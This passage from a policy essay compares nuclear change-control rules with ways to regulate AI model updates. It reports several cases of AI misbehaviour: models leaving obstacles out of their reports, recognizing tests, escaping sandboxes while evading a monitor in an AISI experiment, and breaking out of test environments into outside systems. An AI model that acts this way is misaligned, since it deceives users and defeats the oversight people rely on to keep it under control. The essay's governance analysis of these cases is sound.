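| 3. A known harm becomes more than minimally more severe | Among the company's two most capable releases for cybersecurity tasks | No agreed unit |
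| 4. A safeguard failure does more than minimally more harm | The same gain in cybersecurity | No agreed unit |
| 5. A new kind of harm becomes possible | First public release to reach High capability in AI self-improvement | Yes |
| 6. A safeguard could fail with a result the card does not cover | No specific case | Nobody can rule it out |
| 7. A safeguard passes its limit, or the limit changes | OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses | Yes, if this counts as a limit |
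| 8. A test departs from the one used before | OpenAI had updated some alignment tests in September | Depends on a comparison OpenAI can make |

Under the nuclear rule, a single "yes" is enough to require approval, so OpenAI would have needed it because of criterion 5. The answer to that criterion is clear because OpenAI had already defined the threshold and concluded that the model met it. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting this. But if a "yes" led to months of review, the company would have a reason to interpret its own threshold more narrowly. The regulator would therefore have to write the definition.

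Criterion 7 also leads to a fairly clear answer, but possibly an unhelpful one. OpenAI adjusted the refusals after it noticed that jailbreaks were working more often, so the adjustment was probably an improvement. Under a literal version of the nuclear rule, the adjustment would still need approval, just as a licensee would need approval to lower the design pressure of a corroded containment.

OpenAI could settle criterion 8 with results it already has, because it ran GPT-6 Astra on both the original and the updated alignment tests. If the model looks no better on the updated tests, their results are conservative or essentially the same, and changing the tests needs no approval.

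The first four criteria are harder to apply. The omitted obstacles are a step backward, because a user who isn't told about a missing file may rely on work that the model could not do properly. But a regulator would have to decide how much omission is minimal and whether to count the fix, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes instructions added to Codex, the company's coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. The NRC would probably let a licensee count such a fix if it were functionally linked to the change. For criteria 3 and 4, AI has no unit of harm comparable to the rem. A model that finds more security flaws could make a successful attack worse, but nobody can measure whether the consequences rose by a tenth of the remaining margin.

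GPT-6.2 Astra was a large update, and it was easy to find one criterion with a "yes" answer. The nuclear rule is useful mainly because licensees can justify answering "no" to every criterion for most changes. An honest developer would struggle to answer "no" to criterion 6 for an update to a model's weights, because the developer doesn't know how the weights produce the model's behavior and the model may recognize the tests.

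Changes to some safeguards are much easier to judge than new weights. If a developer replaces a filter that blocks requests about biological weapons, it can run the old and new filters on the same million recorded requests and count how many each one lets through. The developer has no reason to expect a simple filter to act differently during a test. The criteria would therefore work better for filters and access controls, although someone would still have to check that the recorded requests resembled future attacks.

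### Testing at scale, staged release and withdrawal

AI developers can reply that they have ways to manage these problems that no nuclear plant has. For example, a developer can run 163,000 copies of a model, while a plant can't put that many copies of a valve through an accident. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a run that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs 16 cents. The full set would cost about $26,000 per version, which is trivial for a large developer. If each run were a long programming task that read 2 million tokens and wrote 100,000, testing one behavior would cost about $3.3 million per version. That is affordable for a major release, but not for every small update.

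OpenAI already tests at about this scale. It simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. With 54,000 tasks per version, a developer could reliably detect a rise in a behavior's rate from 1.0 to about 1.2 percent. Simulations based on real work may also be harder for a model to recognize as tests.

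OpenAI used the pattern of real conversations with an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, to predict that 99.9534 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate OpenAI's harassment policy, which leaves 466 violations per million outputs. Detecting a 10 percent rise from that rate would take about 3.5 million outputs per version, which a popular chatbot produces quickly. The prediction depends on people using the new model the way they used the old one, and a more capable model may attract different uses.

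Staged release avoids much of the problem of models recognizing tests, because the developer measures behavior in real use. If a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day and the developer gives the new version to 1 percent of users, one day provides about a million conversations. That is more than enough to distinguish a 1.0 percent rate of bad conversations from a 1.1 percent rate, as long as the developer can recognize the bad ones. If an automated grader caught every bad conversation but also flagged 2 percent of the good ones, the number of conversations needed would roughly triple, to about 480,000.

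To catch more deliberate misbehavior, the developer would depend on monitors that may miss it. In one AISI experiment, researchers asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs. When it tried, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, so AISI still considers monitoring useful.

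A developer that notices a problem can withdraw the model within days or even hours. This is a strong reason to allow more freedom for updates whose likely harms are mild and visible, such as flattery or sloppy reporting. Withdrawal doesn't help with open-weight models, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. Restoring last week's version also can't undo a cyberattack, and a staged release is a poor way to learn about harms so severe that even one case is unacceptable.

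Nuclear licensees also rely on judgment. Most of their evaluations contain no calculated probability, and for digital equipment they can use a qualitative argument that a shared software failure is sufficiently unlikely. AI developers' inability to measure a 10 percent increase is not a fair reason to reject fixed criteria for AI, because nuclear engineers often can't measure one either.

But nuclear engineers usually make these judgments about equipment with a known function and a limited set of ways to fail. The NRC also did not intend its guidance on such arguments to cover replacing the systems that shut down a reactor. A general-purpose model that can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems is more like a reactor shutdown system than a cooling fan. An inspector would find it hard to check a developer's written judgment that an update to such a model changed nothing important,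 even if the developer kept every test result.

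## What a similar rule for AI developers would require

A nuclear licensee can decide for itself whether a change needs prior approval because the NRC has already approved the plant. No US agency has approved an AI model in this way, so a developer that applied the nuclear criteria to an update today would be preserving a level of safety that only the developer had accepted.

Copying the criteria would therefore be easier than reproducing the several other arrangements the change rule depends on. Only some of those arrangements apply to AI developers.

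| What the nuclear rule relies on | Closest equivalent for AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A license that the NRC can suspend | None in the US; the EU can order a developer to withdraw a model |
| A baseline that the NRC reviewed | System cards and safety frameworks that developers write and approve themselves |
| Inspectors at the site | None; six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, and Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
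| Records that inspectors can read | The EU can demand documents and access to models; auditors in Illinois will see unredacted files |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation in Illinois from 2027; up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue in the EU |

Illinois has the closest thing to a license for AI developers in the United States. From January 1, 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, while a developer must have annual revenue above $500 million to count as large. The law creates a register of developers, and the state cannot refuse to list one because its model is unsafe.

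The other American penalties are small too. From 2027, the Illinois attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with the NRC's theoretical maximum of $136 million for a violation that lasts a year. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a Senate bill from September that would bring AI penalties closer to the nuclear level. The bill, from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

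### Auditors in place of inspectors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies agreed to set up controls on their models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

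The companies agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against, and there is no deadline for them to finish.

The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree to an audit too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, so she has an interest in strict qualifications, but she is right about the gap. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, also objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight.

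Illinois law addresses several of these complaints. Starting in 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

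The audit covers compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, which must explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. An auditor could therefore check whether the developer applied its own definition of such a change to last year's updates. If the definition is too loose, the auditor can recommend a better one, but the developer has still complied.

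The act also does not require a developer to keep a record of each update it considered too small to report, so the auditor may have little or no evidence of those decisions to review. The state sees the audit report only after the developer has made the permitted redactions, whereas an NRC inspector can read the licensee's own files.

### Incident reports and the EU's powers

State laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, and Illinois will shorten this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

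These reports will probably be rare because the definition of an incident is narrow. In Illinois, an incident counts if a stolen or uncontrolled model kills or injures someone, if a catastrophe happens, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of one. California's definition is almost identical. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, so even if the Illinois law had been in force, it probably would not have required a report unless the models had deceived OpenAI itself. Nuclear licensees have to report some conditions even when nobody is harmed, which is why Northeast Utilities had to tell the NRC about its early fuel offloads in 1993.

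Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). The EU has since gained much stronger powers than any American state. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A developer with $20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $600 million.

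The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The NRC has more than 36 resident inspectors, plus the specialists in its regional offices.

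Employees may be a better source of information than audits or incident reports. The Millstone offloads became public only because of an engineer at Northeast Utilities. From January 2027, Illinois will protect employees who report dangers or violations and require large developers to run an anonymous reporting process. The EU already has a confidential reporting channel.

### What writers on AI take from nuclear regulation

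*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of them concern weapons, treaties or international agencies. A smaller, newer group looks at domestic safety regulation and uses the NRC as one of its models. These writers generally want a single regulator with its own technical experts, and some want developers to show that their risks stay below limits set in advance. Others borrow the nuclear industry's rules on liability or learning from accidents.

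Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology say that AI has countless uses, changes quickly and leaves no physical material to count. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even where a nuclear policy would fail for AI, because we can learn from why it would fail. That is a reasonable defense of the research, but a regulator who wants to borrow a nuclear rule still needs one that works for AI.

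Many of the criticisms apply to an international inspectorate for AI and matter less to a domestic change rule, which deals with known companies at known addresses. The objection that AI has countless uses still applies, because a nuclear plant has one purpose and its safety analysis report can therefore list the accidents that matter. The domestic lessons in Hatz's review mostly concern how to approve, audit and insure a technology, and they offer little guidance on what should happen when a developer changes an approved model. At least four designs for a change rule are possible.

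### Letting the developer decide and inspecting later

The design closest to 50.59 would have a regulator write the criteria and the developer's staff apply them. The developer would keep a record and release the update unless it met one of the criteria.

The best argument for a similar rule is the speed of AI releases. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, OpenAI would release four more versions in the 12 months that the NRC allows itself for an ordinary license amendment, not counting changes to instructions and filters.

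Inspection could also work better than it does at nuclear plants, because everything a developer changes is a computer file. A regulator could require a log that automatically records every change to the weights, instructions, tools and filters, and stores a copy of each version. The inspector's list would then not depend on which changes staff thought worth listing. Such a log would have captured the unauthorized edit to Grok's instructions in May 2025. An inspector could also run the old version again, which is impossible with a scrapped steam generator.

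None of this solves the problem at San Onofre, where the same error made the new generators look both safe and exempt from review. An AI developer whose tests miss a danger will conclude in good faith that the update needs no approval. By the time an inspector disagrees, people may have downloaded the weights or used the model in an attack.

Commercial pressure is probably worse in AI as well. A utility that waits for an amendment can usually keep selling power from its existing equipment. A developer that waits may lose customers to a competitor's newer model, so an employee who answers "yes" to a criterion could cost the company a lot of revenue. Unlike the voluntary frameworks, a binding rule would at least impose the same delay on every developer.

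### Approving a plan for future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally treats changes to medical devices much as the NRC treats changes to plants. The manufacturer decides whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If not, it records its reasoning and goes ahead. This is awkward for AI software that the manufacturer wants to retrain regularly, because it may have to make that decision again each time. In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers another option, called a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices two years later.

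Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and finds 90 percent of them. It wants to retrain the software every year on images from more hospitals. With made-up numbers, the plan would work like this:

1. The company describes the changes it intends to make. They have to be specific, and the software must keep its intended use. Retraining on more chest X-rays qualifies, but learning to find tumors would not.
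2. It writes a protocol for making them. This covers where the new images come from, how the company retrains the software, which tests the new version must pass, and how the company will deliver the update and tell users. The protocol might require the new version to find at least 90 percent of collapsed lungs in 1,000 X-rays kept out of training, and to raise false alarms on no more than 5 percent of healthy patients.
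3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device itself, before the device goes on sale.
5. Each year, the company retrains and tests the software. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application, and it keeps the results on file.

If the new version found 93 percent of collapsed lungs but raised false alarms on 7 percent of healthy patients, the company could not release it under the plan. It would have to ask the FDA for permission, even if some hospitals preferred that version. It would normally have to ask before changing the plan, too.

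The great advantage of this design is that the company and the regulator agree on the tests and passing scores before anyone knows how a particular update will perform, so nobody can adjust the standard to let a late release pass. The NRC's proposed programs for checking computer models follow a similar idea.

An AI developer could write plans for replacing a filter, editing standing instructions or giving a model a new tool. Each plan would list the tests to run and the largest acceptable increase in bad behavior. The regulator could keep some of the test questions secret so the developer could not train the model to pass them.

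But software that reads X-rays does one task, and doctors can establish the right answers. A general-purpose model has no such limit on its use. A developer could write "monthly training to improve programming" in a plan, but it could not describe all the effects, because training on a narrow task can cause misbehavior in unrelated areas (emergent misalignment). The tests would have to cover far more than programming, and the model might recognize that it was being tested. Plans would therefore work better for changes to filters, instructions and tools than for new weights.

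### Approving every major update

A regulator could instead require approval before the release of any major update. San Onofre is a good argument for this, since a review might have stopped the design before installation. The argument is stronger for AI models that could cause irreversible harm, and strongest for open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw.

The regulator would need a fairly small staff to review major updates. If five developers each released five major updates a year, the regulator would have 25 reviews, compared with the 355 amendment reviews that the NRC completed in four quarters. If each review took six specialists four weeks, the reviews would take 600 weeks of work a year, or about 13 full-time people. If each developer needed approval for 50 changes a year, the regulator would need about 130 people, most of them reviewing trivial edits.

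Four weeks is still more than a third of the time between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Delaying a version that fixes a safety problem also leaves that problem in place longer. And a developer could avoid review by splitting a major update into several minor ones, unless the regulator compared each version with the last one it had approved, as Google does in its own framework.

The more basic objection is that a reviewer may be no better able to judge an AI model than its developer is. NRC staff disagreed about whether they would have caught San Onofre's faulty flow model, and they at least understood how steam generators work. An approval based on tests that the AI model can recognize as tests might only make people overconfident. Even so, a reviewer could require the developer to explain an unusual result in writing.

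### Keeping a safety case up to date

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). For an AI model, one claim might be that the model cannot help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. The developer would present test results and explain how they support the claim.

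The claim can become false after release, even if the developer changes nothing, because users find new jailbreaks and build new tools around the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended safety cases for both self-regulation and government regulation but left open when and how developers should update them. Two months later, Cârlan and colleagues proposed an answer in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), borrowed from the self-driving car industry, where companies also have to revise their safety arguments as the software and the roads change.

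Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for offensive cyber capabilities. The software links each claim to its evidence and to indicators with set limits. For a claim about cyberattacks, the indicators might be the model's score on a hacking test and the number of confirmed attacks by its users. If an update raises the score above the limit, the software flags the claim and every conclusion that depends on it. People then have to find new evidence, add a safeguard or withdraw the claim.

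This would address the failure at Millstone, where nobody compared the safety analysis report with what the crews were doing. It is also the only one of the four designs that covers cases where the danger changes but the model stays the same.

However, the software can check only what somebody has included. Cârlan and colleagues explicitly do not address whether the original argument is correct. The safety analysis report did not mention San Onofre's flow model, so criterion 8 did not cover it, and such a system would have missed it too.

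Feakins and colleagues object more generally that AI researchers mostly write safety cases to justify a release, after the important choices about training are over. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not just because of a good test flight. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision the company has already made. Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety cases into fixed standards, because the method is meant to adapt to each system. A regulator that combined a safety case with criteria like those in 50.59 would have to accept some of the rigidity they dislike.

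A dynamic safety case also doesn't specify who decides what to do about a flagged claim. It could replace the safety analysis report, but a regulator would still need a rule for when the developer may act without prior approval.

### Three past updates under each design

The designs would have treated some familiar updates quite differently. The table gives a best guess at how each would have handled GPT-6.2 Astra and two failures from 2025.

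| Design | GPT-4o's flattery | Grok's July instructions | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment, later inspection | Probably released, with a record of what staff considered | Released if staff screened it out | Approval needed for its new level of self-improvement capability |
| Approved plan for changes | Outside the plan, unless it allowed training on user ratings | Tested before release | Outside the plan |
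| Approval of major updates | Released as a minor update | Released as a minor update | Reviewed before release |
| Dynamic safety case | Flagged if an indicator measured flattery | Probably flagged by checks on live posts | Flagged, so OpenAI would have to revise its argument |

Requiring approval only for major updates would have missed both failures from 2025, because nobody at the time considered those changes major. The approved plan handles these cases best because it also requires tests for small changes. Every design leads to closer review of GPT-6.2 Astra.

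A regulator could therefore combine these approaches, letting developers make routine changes under approved plans but requiring approval for a model that reaches a new danger threshold. A current safety case would be the baseline, and inspectors would check the log for changes handled under the wrong process. Regulators and developers would argue over where the boundaries lie, much as the NRC and the industry argued over "design function".

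### Urgent fixes

Any rule that requires approval or lengthy tests needs an exception for emergencies. A separate nuclear regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a licensee depart from its license or technical specifications when it must act immediately to protect the public and sees no adequate way to do so within them. A licensed senior operator must first approve the departure, and the licensee must notify the NRC as soon as practical, within an hour at most.

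If users discover a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the developer should be able to tighten a filter, disable a tool or restore an earlier version the same day, then notify the regulator and write the evaluation. OpenAI's adjustment to GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals was a fix of this kind.

The exception for urgent changes should cover restrictions but not new weights, because otherwise developers could call many ordinary updates urgent. A nuclear operator sometimes has to break a rule because stopping is not safe, but an AI developer can nearly always withdraw the model instead. Restrictions can also do harm. An overly strict filter, for example, could block the people who defend networks against attack, so the developer should still have to evaluate the change within a few days.

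### Use inside the company before release

A nuclear plant cannot run before it has a license, but developers use their models long before releasing them. Several recent incidents happened before release. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organizations' systems from test environments, and Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own, according to Mascellino. A rule that applied only at release would have taken effect too late to prevent these incidents.

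California requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Illinois will require the same when its act takes effect in January 2027. A developer working at GPT-6.2 Astra's pace could finish a model, use it internally and release it before the next summary was due. The accord covers training as well as use, but it is not legally binding.

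It is also becoming harder to tell when a model has been released. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to selected partners, including banks and big technology companies, and had just added 150 organizations. This limited access already counts as deployment under the Illinois definition because outsiders can use the model, but a developer could give the same model to thousands of its own employees without triggering a transparency report.

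A regulator could not sensibly require approval before any internal use, since the developer has to run a model to test it. It could instead require approval before the model gets access to the internet or to the company's own systems. Similarly, the NRC lets a licensee install new equipment, but not use it, before the NRC approves the license amendment. This requirement would matter most if releases also needed approval, because a developer waiting for a decision has a strong incentive to use the finished model to help build the next one.

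### Finding the inspectors

All four designs need people who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. Even the NRC, with decades of experience, had a near-beginner review San Onofre's steam generator paperwork. Few people can judge the safety of a frontier model, and many of them work for the companies an inspector would visit.

One proposal in Hatz's review would have private auditors check a developer's management and security under public supervision, while a government body tests the models for the most serious dangers. This division makes sense because auditors already know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, and the UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government team can test frontier models competently. However, the institute has no power to stop a release, and the EU's office, which has that power, is much newer to testing.

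Funding should be the smaller problem. Nuclear licensees pay for the NRC's reviews by the hour, and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its act. A regulator funded this way could pay well enough to attract experts, but it would need rules about how soon they could inspect a former employer or go back to work for one.
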